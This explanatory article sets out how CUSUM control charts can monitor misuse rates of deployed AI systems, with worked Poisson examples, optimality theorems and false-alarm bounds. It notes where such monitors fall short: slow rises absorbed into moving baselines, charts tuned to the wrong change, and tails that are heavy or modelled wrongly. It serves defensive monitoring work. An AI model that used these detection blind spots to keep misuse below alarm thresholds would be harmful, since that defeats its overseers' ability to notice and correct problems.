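# CUSUM monitoring of misuse rates in deployed AI systems, and its false-alarm guarantees when harm is heavy-tailed

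## What is counted when the misuse of a deployed AI system is monitored?

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical method for detecting a shift in the usual level of a measurement. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. The method keeps a running total of small departures from normal and raises an alarm once that total passes a threshold, so it can detect a change too slight to stand out in any one measurement. Methods derived from it now help to detect epidemics and computer network intrusions.

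A company could use CUSUM to detect a rise in misuse of its AI system. It would track the misuse rate, which is the share of requests, or the number per day in a sample of fixed size, that a human or automatic judge finds to break the usage rules. CUSUM has a mathematical guarantee that limits how often it raises false alarms, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that data on AI harm may not meet. Harmful requests can arrive in bursts, and one incident may do more damage than thousands of others combined.

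### Four streams of data

The most immediate thing to record is whether each request is judged harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company does this for its assistant, Claude. Specially prompted or trained versions of Claude, called classifiers, check for particular kinds of violation during a conversation. If a classifier finds one, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying.

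*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a statistical monitor for individual outputs. A second model estimates, at each step, the probability that the unfolding output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate drops below a threshold. The threshold is set on labelled examples so that no more than a chosen share of safe outputs triggers an alarm. This guarantee covers one output at a time, and the monitor restarts with each output, so it would not detect that unsafe conversations were twice as common this week as last.

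A provider can monitor misuse with a daily count. Each day it draws a fixed number of requests at random, say 100,000, has a judge review them, and records how many broke the rules. The sample size is fixed because traffic grows, and a raw total of violations would double whether the number of users doubled or the misuse per user did.

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Misuse may have grown nearly eightfold, or the company may have gained users, improved its detection or tightened enforcement. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the figures without a denominator. Not every ban reflects harm, since the total includes accounts that broke the rules on supported regions, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the same six months.

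Confirmed incidents are much fewer and arrive more slowly, because each is counted only after investigators have worked out what happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two cases of the kind that would be counted. In one, two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, used groups of AI agents to target roughly fifty organisations and took citizen records from a government agency. In the other, a single subscriber used Claude to do the engineering work for a surveillance platform. A plain count records each of these as one incident, the same as a confirmed case of somebody writing spam.

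Weighting each incident by its severity, a number for how much harm it did, makes serious incidents count for more than minor ones, but someone has to devise the severity scale. Anthropic's framework for thinking about harm covers five dimensions, from physical to societal, but Anthropic describes it as a structured lens, not a formal grading system. The choice of scale matters because measuring incidents in dollars lost would produce a very different stream of data from rating them from one to five, mostly because of the extreme values.

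### Light tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a light tail. An observation more than three standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean turns up about once in 740 draws. One more than six standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in a billion draws, which makes it more than a million times rarer.

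The Pareto distribution behaves quite differently. If m is the smallest possible value, the probability that an observation X exceeds some larger value x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The power α is the tail index. With an index of 2, doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by four, whether x is ten or one million. With an index of 1.5, doubling x divides that probability by only 2.8, so a smaller index means larger extremes. The variance is infinite when the index is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite when the index is 1 or below. An average of past incidents then never converges, however many incidents an analyst collects.

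Formally, a quantity X has a heavy-tailed distribution if its exponential moments, the averages of e^(sX), are infinite for every s above zero. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed. The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal, is also heavy-tailed, even though its mean and variance are finite.

The first two streams, verdicts on requests and daily counts, cannot be heavy-tailed by this definition because both are bounded. A verdict is either zero or one, and a daily count cannot exceed the sample size, although it may vary more than it would if events were independent. Severity measured in money or in people affected has no comparable limit.

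### How rare the events are

The most useful public figures on frequency come from OpenAI, and they measure undesirable behaviour by models, which is slightly different from misuse. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to their release. They had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, and a grader model checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. For comparison, they estimated rates in real ChatGPT traffic from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

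The most common failures were roughly ten thousand times as frequent as the rarest. The lowest nonzero rate the method can measure is about 0.001%, or one event in a sample of 100,000 replies. A failure with that true rate would not appear in more than a third of such samples, and the true rate must be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. When the WildChat rates were used to forecast live traffic, 95% of them fell within a factor of about eleven of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too imprecise to set the normal level on a chart meant to detect a 25% rise.

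*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often graders flagged live replies from GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Of every 100,000 replies, they flagged 110.2 for disallowed sexual content, 15.9 for help with violent wrongdoing and 4.6 for extremism. At these rates, an audit of 10,000 replies a day would find one or two flagged for help with violent wrongdoing each day, and one flagged for extremism about every two days.

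All these figures measure the model's behavior, regardless of users' intent. The category for violent wrongdoing, for example, counts only requests that the model complied with. Its rate would stay flat if ten times as many would-be attackers used the model and it refused them all, but would rise if an update weakened the model's refusals, even if users' intent stayed the same. Some of the 19 categories, such as fabricated facts, don't require a malicious user. The OpenAI figures indicate how rare the events in an audited sample may be, but measuring the true misuse rate requires judging the requests themselves.

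### Why a rate needs its own alarm

Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and the number of these requests doubles after somebody posts a new trick for disguising them. Even if the filter still stops 95%, twice as many get through. The provider can't see this increase in any single verdict, but can see it in the rate and then look for a cause, such as the posted trick, a botched model update or a new group of users. Anthropic therefore monitors traffic beyond single prompts and accounts to learn how prevalent particular harms are. It also summarizes many interactions together to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation.

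In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) proposes, as a general principle, monitoring deployed language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with statistical process control, the discipline that developed around factory control charts. The aim is to detect changes in the system's behaviour rather than to judge individual answers. Each completed interaction, meaning the prompt, the response and any feedback, yields a number that summarises a property such as safety. An analyst estimates how that number normally behaves, then applies a rule that raises an alarm when it shows a lasting departure. The alarm might lead to human review or the suspension of a feature.

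Xie also points out that users adapt to earlier responses, so the observations depend on one another, a problem that is mostly absent in factories. The piece is a position paper without experiments, written as an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*. It gives no threshold and reports no false-alarm rate on live traffic, so support for using such charts on AI misuse still has to come from theory and data elsewhere.

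### Why repeated tests go wrong

The standard way to check whether a rate has risen is a significance test. An analyst collects a sample of planned size, calculates the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if the rate had not changed (the p-value), and declares a rise if that probability is below 5%. A single test produces a false positive at most 5% of the time, but monitoring repeats the test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false positive.

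People who run clinical trials met this problem long ago. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the overall chance of a false positive when an analyst repeatedly tests accumulating data at the 5% level and the treatments do not differ. The chance is 14% after five looks, 25% after twenty and 37% after a hundred, and it reaches 100% with no limit on the number of looks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, drew the same conclusion for online experiments, where anyone can check a dashboard at any time. Someone who stops at the first p-value below the limit is certain to find an effect eventually, even if none exists.

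The inflation is also large at realistic sample sizes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) used simulated surveys to compare an ordinary test with one designed for continuous monitoring. When results were checked after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, the ordinary test gave false positives in about 35% of runs, while the other test did so in fewer than 5%.

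False alarms accumulate more slowly when a growing body of data is tested repeatedly, because the tests share data, than when each test uses a fresh sample. A provider that tests a fresh sample every day at the 5% level can expect a false alarm every 20 days on average, and has a 64% chance of at least one in the first 20 days. If it tests 19 categories this way, the number Sheahan and Carroll followed, it should expect almost one false alarm a day.

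A stricter limit helps only when data arrive slowly. In Bzik's industrial example, a machine takes a measurement every four minutes, and each measurement has about a 1 in 370 chance of a false signal. At 360 measurements a day, that again produces nearly one false alarm daily. Pooling all the data since launch has a different drawback. After 300 quiet days, ten bad days hardly change the average.

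### In control, out of control

Control charts are designed for monitoring that has no planned end, and their vocabulary comes from manufacturing. A stream is in control while it follows its usual distribution and out of control after that distribution changes. A false alarm is an alarm that comes before any change. The detection delay is the number of observations from the change to the alarm. Since almost any usable rule will eventually raise a false alarm, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, measure false alarms by the mean time until one occurs.

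Lowering CUSUM's threshold shortens the detection delay but makes false alarms more likely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change after 60 further observations. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

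Anyone monitoring misuse has to choose a baseline that counts as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), which covers groups of interacting AI agents, allows the baseline to be either a fixed initial period or a moving window of recent observations. A moving window adjusts to harmless drift, but a slow rise in misuse would also become part of the baseline.

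The oldest rule for raising an alarm is Walter Shewhart's, from the 1920s. It compares each observation with a limit, commonly three standard deviations from the mean, and ignores earlier observations. Xie and colleagues note that a version of it is the best possible rule for detecting a change at the moment it happens. It therefore suits sudden large jumps, but is less suited to small changes.

At the GPT-5.4 rate for violent wrongdoing, a daily audit of 100,000 replies would find 15.9 violations on average. If violations occur independently, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is about 4. The Shewhart rule raises an alarm at 28 or more violations, which gives a false alarm about once in 264 days. If the true rate rises by a quarter, the rule takes 20 days on average to raise an alarm. Five days in a row with 24 violations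 each would total 120, more than four standard deviations above the normal total of about 80, but the rule would raise no alarm because no single day reached 28.

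## How does Page's CUSUM turn a stream of counts into an alarm?

Factory inspectors also needed to catch runs of moderately bad results on production lines, and CUSUM grew out of attempts to do so.

### From factory inspection to a running total

By the 1920s, manufacturers had a working definition of normal variation. *Quality Control* (1927), a paper from Bell Labs, describes a controlled product as one whose quality varies from its average no more than chance can explain. A larger deviation suggests an assignable cause, such as a worn tool.

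That definition is awkward to apply when inspectors can only class items as satisfactory or defective, because even a process that is working properly produces some defective items. In *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective*, Anscombe, Godwin and Plackett (1947) studied inspection schemes based on how closely defective items follow one another, since several in rapid succession may mean that quality has fallen. Frank Anscombe later supervised E. S. Page's doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and Page published "Continuous Inspection Schemes" in *Biometrika* in 1954.

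Page's method gives every observation a score and keeps a running total that never falls below zero. If W(n) is the total after observation n, then

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + score(n)),

starting from W(0) = 0. The chart raises an alarm the first time W(n) reaches a threshold h. The analyst chooses scores that are negative on average in control and positive on average after the change of interest, so the total stays near zero in normal times and climbs once the change has happened.

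An alarm is a reason to investigate. *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures* (Byrd, 1980) describes a factory procedure in which staff check whether something in the process has really changed. They correct the process if it has, or record a false alarm if it hasn't, and then restart the chart.

The reset at zero comes from an older procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding between two hypotheses. An analyst adds up the evidence for one hypothesis over the other and stops when the sum reaches an upper or lower limit. In monitoring, a verdict of "no change" is not final, because a change may still come later. According to the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms*, Page's key idea was to restart the test whenever it ended in that verdict, and to stop only when it indicated a change. Page set the lower limit at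 zero on intuition, and later proofs confirmed that choice.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the same total in another way. Suppose an analyst asks each day which start date for the change would best fit the data so far. For each possible date, the analyst adds up all the scores since then. W(n) is the largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative. Each new score is added to every sum, so the leading date stays ahead unless its sum drops below zero, in which case a new start date fits better. The analyst therefore needs to store only W(n), however long the chart has been running.

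### Scoring a request, or a day of requests

The recursion works with many kinds of score, but the main theorems use the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier an observation is under the distribution after the change than under the one before it. The likelihoods of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms can be added in a running total. If the analyst has both distributions right, the score is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it.

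Suppose a provider audits a random sample of 100,000 requests a day. Normally 20 of them are harmful, a misuse rate of 0.02%, and the provider wants to know if the number rises to 30.

One option is to score each request as the judge reviews it. A single yes-or-no verdict follows a Bernoulli distribution, which has one parameter, the probability of a yes. If that probability is p0 before the change and p1 after it, the two possible scores are

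harmful: ln(p1/p0)

harmless: ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

With p0 = 0.0002 and p1 = 0.0003, a harmful request adds 0.405 to the total and a harmless one subtracts about 0.0001, so one harmful request cancels about 4,050 harmless ones. In normal times, harmful requests average one in 5,000, which is too few to stop the total from falling. At the higher rate they average one in 3,333, and the total rises.

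The other option is to score the whole day at once. With independent requests the daily count x is Poisson, with mean λ0 before the change and λ1 after it. The probability of a count x under a mean λ is e^(−λ) λ^x / x!. When the analyst divides the later probability by the earlier one, the factorials cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is

score(x) = x ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0).

This is a straight line in x, so each further harmful request adds the same amount to the score. The same is true for distributions in the exponential family, a large class that includes the Bernoulli, the Poisson and the normal. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, write the score for that class as θx − b(θ), where θ measures the size of the change and b(θ) is a constant subtracted each time. For Poisson counts, θ is ln(λ1/λ0) and b(θ) is λ1 − λ0.

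The arithmetic becomes easier if the analyst divides everything by ln(λ1/λ0). The score is then just x − k, where

k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0).

This k, called the reference value, is subtracted from each day's count. In the example it is 10/ln 1.5, or about 24.7, slightly below the midpoint between 20 and 30. If the model is right, a log-likelihood threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, ensures an average of at least 1,000 days before a false alarm. Dividing that threshold by ln 1.5 converts it to the same units as the counts and gives h = 17.0 harmful requests.

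The two options lead to nearly the same chart, because the Bernoulli scores over a day with x harmful requests add up to almost exactly the Poisson score, 0.405x − 10. However, a chart updated after each request can raise an alarm during the day, while the daily chart can do so only once the day's count is complete.

### Ten invented days

The counts in this table are invented. The true mean is 20 for the first five days and 30 for the last five.

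| Day | Harmful requests | Count minus 24.7 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −7.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 19 | −5.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | −8.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | +3.3 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 32 | +7.3 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 23 | −1.7 | 8.9 |
| 9 | 31 | +6.3 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 33 | +8.3 | 23.5 |

The count on day 3 is a little high, but the count on day 4 is low enough to return the total to zero. The total climbs from day 6. The low count on day 8 subtracts only 1.7 from the 10.6 already accumulated, and on day 10 the total passes 17.0 and the chart raises an alarm. The total was last at zero on day 5, so the best-fitting start date for the change is day 6. That is correct here, but in real data the estimate could easily be a few days off.

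The reset prevents a long quiet period from delaying the alarm. In control, the score averages about −4.7 a day, so without the reset, 300 quiet days would leave the total near −1,400. At the post-change average of +5.3 a day, the total would then take more than 260 days to get back to zero.

### The same days under a Shewhart rule

A Shewhart rule with the usual limit of three standard deviations would raise an alarm at 34 or more harmful requests in a day, since the standard deviation here is about 4.5. No day in the table reaches 34, so the rule raises no alarm. Even if the mean is 30, five days in a row would stay below 34 about 23% of the time.

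Suppose instead that one day brings 38 harmful requests after a quiet week. The Shewhart rule raises an alarm that evening, but the CUSUM total rises only from 0 to 13.3. When the total starts at zero, it takes at least 42 harmful requests in a single day to trigger the CUSUM alarm. If the count drops back to 20 the next day, the total falls to 8.6 and will probably return to zero within a few days. An operator who wants to detect one-day spikes of that size should keep a Shewhart rule running as well.

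Comparing how quickly the two rules detect a lasting rise is fair only if their false alarms are similarly rare. The Shewhart rule's limit of 34 gives a false alarm about once in 372 days. Raising the limit to 36 makes that about once in 1,240 days, which is closer to the CUSUM chart's guaranteed minimum of 1,000. With the higher limit, the Shewhart rule takes 6.4 days on average to detect a rise from 20 to 30 a day, and the CUSUM chart takes about four. The gap is modest because a rise of ten a day is more than two standard deviations, and it widens for smaller rises.

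*Change Detection Algorithms* presents both rules as repeated tests. The Shewhart rule tests batches of a fixed size, here one day. A week-long batch would help with small rises, but then even an enormous jump might go unreported until the week was over. CUSUM doesn't fix the length in advance. It uses the data since its total was last at zero, which can cover one day or forty.

### What the optimality theorems prove

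Statisticians often describe CUSUM as optimal, in a precise sense. Page judged a scheme by two averages. The in-control average run length, ARL0, is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The out-of-control average run length, ARL1, is the mean number until an alarm when the change is present from the start. But real changes are seldom present from the start, and the delay can depend on when they occur. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that, among rules with a given minimum ARL0, none has the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change.

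Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, got round this by measuring the worst case. His measure is the mean delay from the change to the alarm, given the observations before the change, for whichever history and change date make that delay longest. Lorden compared all rules whose ARL0 is at least some number γ (gamma). These rules may use past observations in any way, but not future ones.

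The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves the total at zero when the change arrives, because any positive total is already closer to the alarm threshold. The chart is then in the same position as on its first day, so Lorden's worst-case delay equals ARL1, as Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) point out in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. This makes the worst-case delay easy to compute.

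Lorden's theorem is asymptotic. As γ grows without limit, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest delay that any rule could achieve tends to one. Both delays grow like

ln γ / I,

where I is the average log-likelihood score per observation after the change, a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler information. In the example, I is 30 × 0.405 − 10, or about 2.16 a day. For γ = 1,000 the formula gives 3.2 days, somewhat short of the actual figure of about four, partly because the total usually overshoots the threshold when it crosses. The logarithm is good news for operators. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about one day to the delay.

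A limit theorem doesn't rule out the possibility that some other rule does better at the values of γ people actually use. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every γ, not only in the limit, if the analyst sets the threshold so that ARL0 equals γ. A threshold of ln 1,000 ensures an ARL0 of at least 1,000 days but usually produces a longer one, and the chart is then optimal for the longer figure. An operator content with 1,000 days could therefore lower the threshold and detect changes slightly sooner.

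Both theorems assume that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the observations are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. A factory engineer might know from experience how a machine behaves when a particular part wears out. An AI provider may have months of data on normal traffic, though that may not be enough to establish the normal rate. It has little basis for knowing the size of a future rise in misuse.

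The result also depends on measuring delay in the worst case. The main alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, adds the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest average delay when the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts. That setting may describe a misuse monitor that runs for years better than Lorden's worst case does. However, Moustakides and colleagues compared the two procedures on normally distributed data and found a significant difference only for small changes.

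The Shewhart rule is optimal under Lorden's criterion in one special case, when its threshold on the likelihood ratio is at most one, according to *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014). With a threshold that low, CUSUM and the Shewhart rule are the same, because any observation that favours a change triggers an alarm before evidence can accumulate. In the running example, a threshold of one means an alarm at 25 or more harmful requests and a false alarm about every six days, which few operators would tolerate.

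### When the rise is not the one expected

Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM loses its optimality when the true distributions differ from the assumed ones, and that the loss depends on how far they differ. To illustrate the size of the loss, suppose the provider in the running example has tuned the chart to a rise to 30, but the true mean rises to 23 or 60. The table gives the mean number of days to an alarm when the change is present from the start. It includes a second CUSUM chart tuned to 23, with k = 21.5 and h = 49.4, which has the same log-likelihood threshold as the first, ln 1,000. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

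| True mean after the change | CUSUM tuned to 30 | CUSUM tuned to 23 | Shewhart rule, limit 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 80 | 31 | 138 |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A rise to 23 is a 15% increase, but 23 is still below the reference value of 24.7. The score therefore averages −1.7 a day, and the total keeps drifting downwards after the change, only more slowly than before. The chart then raises an alarm only after a chance run of high counts, which takes about 80 days. The chart tuned to 23 has a lower reference value, so its total drifts upwards and crosses the threshold in about a month. A chart can reliably detect only rises that take the mean above its reference value, k. Wang and Xie therefore suggest that analysts who expect no particular change can set the assumed change to the smallest one they wish to detect.

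Even the better chart takes a month, and no other rule would be much faster. For a rise from 20 to 23, the information I is only 0.21 a day, and Lorden's formula gives about 32 days for γ = 1,000. More data would shorten the delay, but the provider would have to judge more requests. If it audited a million requests a day, ten times as many as now, the means would be 200 and 230, each day would carry ten times as much information, and the formula would give about three days.

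A rise to 60 causes no such trouble. The first day's count exceeds 41 more than 99% of the time, which is enough by itself to trigger an alarm on the chart tuned to 30. A chart tuned to 60 could not be faster, because the count arrives only once a day. If the provider instead scored each request as it arrived, and requests were spread evenly through the day, the chart tuned to 30 would take about twelve hours to raise an alarm and one tuned to 60 about six.

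Tuning for a small rise adds about two days to the detection delay when the true rise is large, whereas tuning for a large rise can add weeks when the true rise is small. This is a reason to choose the lower target for misuse that builds slowly. For an attack that could do serious harm within hours, the two-day delay may be the worse mistake.

A provider can also run both charts side by side, one of several remedies that Wang and Xie list. Two charts create twice the opportunity for false alarms, but raising each threshold from ln 1,000 to ln 2,000 keeps the combined ARL0 at 1,000 or more. This increase of ln 2, or about 0.7, delays detection by about a third of a day for a rise to 30 and about three days for a rise to 23.

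Lorden's paper also allowed the size of the rise to be unknown. Each day, the procedure searches over start dates and sizes of change, and raises an alarm when the best-fitting combination passes a threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, as γ grows, its delay matches to first order the smallest possible delay for each size of change in the range it covers. The simple recursion no longer works, so the analyst generally has to keep past data and recompute the fit, often within a limited window of recent observations. The computation is trivial for one count a day, but may not be for millions of individually scored requests.

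## What do CUSUM's average run lengths promise, and under what conditions?

The chart in the running example is tuned to detect a rise from 20 harmful requests a day to 30. Its threshold h is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on the log-likelihood scale, which keeps ARL0, the mean time to a false alarm, at 1,000 days or more. The proof of this guarantee is short and shows what the analyst has to get right.

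### The two averages

ARL1, the mean delay when the change is present from the start, is also Lorden's worst-case delay for a CUSUM chart that starts at zero. Lucas and Crosier proposed starting the chart above zero, a version that Polunchenko (2016) describes in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*. This head start shortens ARL1 but not the worst-case delay, because the total can still be at zero when a later change occurs.

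The average run length measures false alarms by the mean time until one occurs rather than by a probability. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the date of the change is unknown and has no probability distribution.

### Why ARL0 is at least e^h

The proof uses likelihood ratios themselves, not their logarithms. Let Λ(x) be how many times likelier a count x is after the change than before it. In the example, Λ(x) = 1.5^x e^(−10), so a day with 20 harmful requests gives a ratio of 0.15 and a day with 30 gives 8.7. To find the in-control mean of this ratio, multiply each possible value by its in-control probability and add the results. If f is the in-control distribution and g the post-change one, the sum is

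Σ f(x) × g(x)/f(x) = Σ g(x) = 1.

The f's cancel, and the probabilities in g add up to one.

Next, consider the Shiryaev-Roberts sum R(n), which adds the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates of the change. It follows the recursion

R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) Λ(n), with R(0) = 0.

When the process is in control, Λ(n) averages one regardless of earlier observations, so the expected value of R(n) given the past is R(n−1) + 1. Subtracting n cancels this average growth of one per observation, so R(n) − n is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value.

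No stopping rule with a fixed time limit can make a fair game profitable. So let the chart run until it raises an alarm, at observation T, or until observation n, whichever comes first. The mean of R at that point equals the mean of min(T, n). If the chart has raised an alarm, some start date has a likelihood ratio of at least e^h, and R is at least as large because it includes that start date. Therefore

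e^h × P(T ≤ n) ≤ mean of min(T, n) ≤ n.

As n grows, the middle term approaches the mean of T, which is ARL0. If the chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, P(T ≤ n) approaches one, so ARL0 is at least e^h. If the chart might never raise one, ARL0 is infinite, so the bound still holds.

The same line also implies that the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations is at most n/e^h. With one observation per day and a threshold of h = ln 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%.

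The proof does not require likelihood ratios to be bounded. A ratio's in-control mean is one even if its variance is infinite, so the guarantee holds for heavy-tailed data if the analyst has modelled the tails correctly. The post-change distribution g need not be correct, because any g whose probabilities add up to one gives the same bound, and a bad guess only delays detection. The observations need not be independent either, as long as each ratio uses the distribution of the new observation given all the earlier ones. But the in-control distribution f must be correct. If the data follow some other distribution, the f's no longer cancel, and the mean ratio can exceed one.

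A head start slightly lowers the guaranteed average run length to false alarm. For a Shiryaev-Roberts chart that starts at r and raises an alarm at A, *An Exact Formula for the Average Run Length to False Alarm* (2014) gives a lower bound of A − r.

### Scores that are not log-likelihood ratios

An analyst may have no model from which to calculate a likelihood ratio, or may have the wrong one. The proof still works if some positive number θ satisfies

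in-control mean of exp(θ × score) = 1.

Then exp(θ × score) takes the place of the likelihood ratio, and an alarm implies that the new version of R is at least exp(θh). The result is

ARL0 ≥ exp(θh).

The exponent is the positive θ at which the mean of exp(θ × score) equals one. It is 1 for a correct log-likelihood ratio, and it usually exists for other light-tailed scores too. The mean is one at θ = 0, drops below one as θ increases because the scores are negative on average, and then climbs back to one because some scores are positive. A heavy-tailed score has no such exponent, because the mean is infinite for every θ above zero.

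Suppose the provider in the running example assumes a normal mean of 20 harmful requests a day, but the true mean is 5% higher, at 21. Solving the equation gives θ = 0.77, so the guaranteed ARL0 falls from 1,000 days to about 210.

The bound also holds when the mean of exp(θ × score) is less than one. Flynn and Yoo (2019) give a different proof that covers this case in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*. They treat every observation as the start of a separate test. If nothing changes, each test has a probability of at most exp(−θh) of ever reaching the threshold. By a theorem of Lorden's, ARL0 is then at least the reciprocal of that probability.

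Flynn and Yoo use this result for a chart that requires no formula for the in-control distribution. The chart compares pairs of new observations with pairs from a stored reference sample using a bounded measure of similarity, so Flynn and Yoo can calculate a safe exponent from the bound alone. But that exponent is very conservative. With the values in their illustration, setting the threshold to guarantee a mean of 1,000 observations before a false alarm gives an upper bound of about 12,000 observations on the detection delay. The chart may detect changes much sooner in practice, but the theory doesn't establish that it will.

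*Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2026) develops a more general theory of charts whose score is not the log-likelihood ratio. The theory assumes that the logarithm of the mean of exp(θ × score) is finite and smooth from θ = 0 to beyond the exponent, which is the positive value of θ at which the logarithm returns to zero. This assumption excludes uncapped heavy-tailed scores.

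Their measure of false alarms also differs from ARL0. They give the change date a probability distribution and penalize each observation by which an alarm is early κ (kappa) times as much as one observation of delay. An alarm one day before a real change is therefore penalized much less than one a year before it. The best threshold then grows roughly like ln κ divided by the exponent, which is increased slightly to allow for the chance that the change has already happened. In one simulated model, their approximations were close once κ reached about 25.

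### Calculating an ARL

The exponential bound is easy to use, but it can be far below the true ARL0 because R includes many start dates besides the best one, and because the total usually overshoots the threshold when it crosses. Three standard methods give a closer figure.

Page's is an integral equation. Let L(x) be the mean number of further observations before an alarm when the total is currently x. The next observation sends the total to zero, to some level y below the threshold, or past the threshold, so

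L(x) = 1 + L(0) F(−x) + ∫₀^h K(y − x) L(y) dy.

Here K is the density of the score, and F(−x) is the probability that the score is −x or lower. L(0) is ARL0 when K and F come from the in-control distribution, and ARL1 when they come from the post-change distribution. The equation seldom has a closed-form solution, so analysts replace the integral with a sum over a grid of points and solve the resulting linear equations. Polunchenko shows that a single calculation can produce both average run lengths, because the density of a log-likelihood ratio z after the change is e^z times its density before the change.

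D. Brook and D. A. Evans published the second method in 1972. They treated the chart as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The analyst divides the range from zero to h into narrow bands and tabulates the probability of moving from each band to every other. If Q is this table without the moves that trigger an alarm, and Id is the identity matrix, the mean run lengths from the various bands are

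(Id − Q)^(−1) × (a column of ones).

This is the same algebra as solving Page's equation on a grid. The method can be exact for counts. For example, if the provider measures the total in harmful requests and rounds k to 24.5 and h to 17, the total is always a multiple of one half, and the chain needs only 34 states. Powers of Q also give the probability of an alarm by any given day.

Page's description of CUSUM as a series of repeated tests allows a rough check of ARL0 by hand, whereas a Markov chain calculation requires a computer for most charts. ARL0 is the mean length of one test divided by the probability that the test ends in an alarm. In the running example, a test lasts 1.24 days on average, and roughly one in 4,000 ends in an alarm. ARL0 is therefore about 5,000 days, five times the guaranteed minimum.

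The third method is an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For normally distributed scores with mean Δ and variance 1, it is

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where b = h + 1.166.

Adding 1.166 corrects for overshoot. If the scores have mean −0.5 and the threshold is 5, the formula gives an ARL0 of about 938, while a numerical solution gives 930. The exponent for these scores is 1, so the exponential bound is e^5, or only about 148. If the mean after the change is +0.5, the same formula gives an ARL1 of about 10.3.

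Siegmund's formula is much less accurate when the scores are skewed. Poisson counts with a mean of 20 look nearly normal on a graph, but large counts are somewhat more likely than under a normal distribution. Applying the formula to the running example, rescaled to variance 1, gives an ARL0 of nearly 15,000 days, about three times too long. False alarms come from the upper tail of the score, so a small error there can matter more than a good fit elsewhere.

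### How long detection takes

After the change, the total climbs by the mean post-change score, so the delay is roughly

threshold / post-change drift.

For a log-likelihood score, this is Lorden's formula again, which gives 3.2 days in the running example, compared with a true ARL1 of about four days. Cooper and Meyn's more precise formula adds a term that approaches a constant as the threshold rises. Flynn and Yoo give an upper bound, whose extra term is the mean square of the score's positive part divided by the square of the drift. Their bound is about 5.2 days in the running example. Unlike the bound on ARL0, it requires that mean square to be finite after the change, which limits how heavy the score's upper tail can be.

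The drift alone doesn't tell an analyst whether a score is good, because doubling every score doubles the drift without adding any information. The threshold must double as well to keep the same guarantee. To guarantee an ARL0 of γ, the analyst needs a threshold of ln γ/θ, which makes the delay about

ln γ / (θ × drift).

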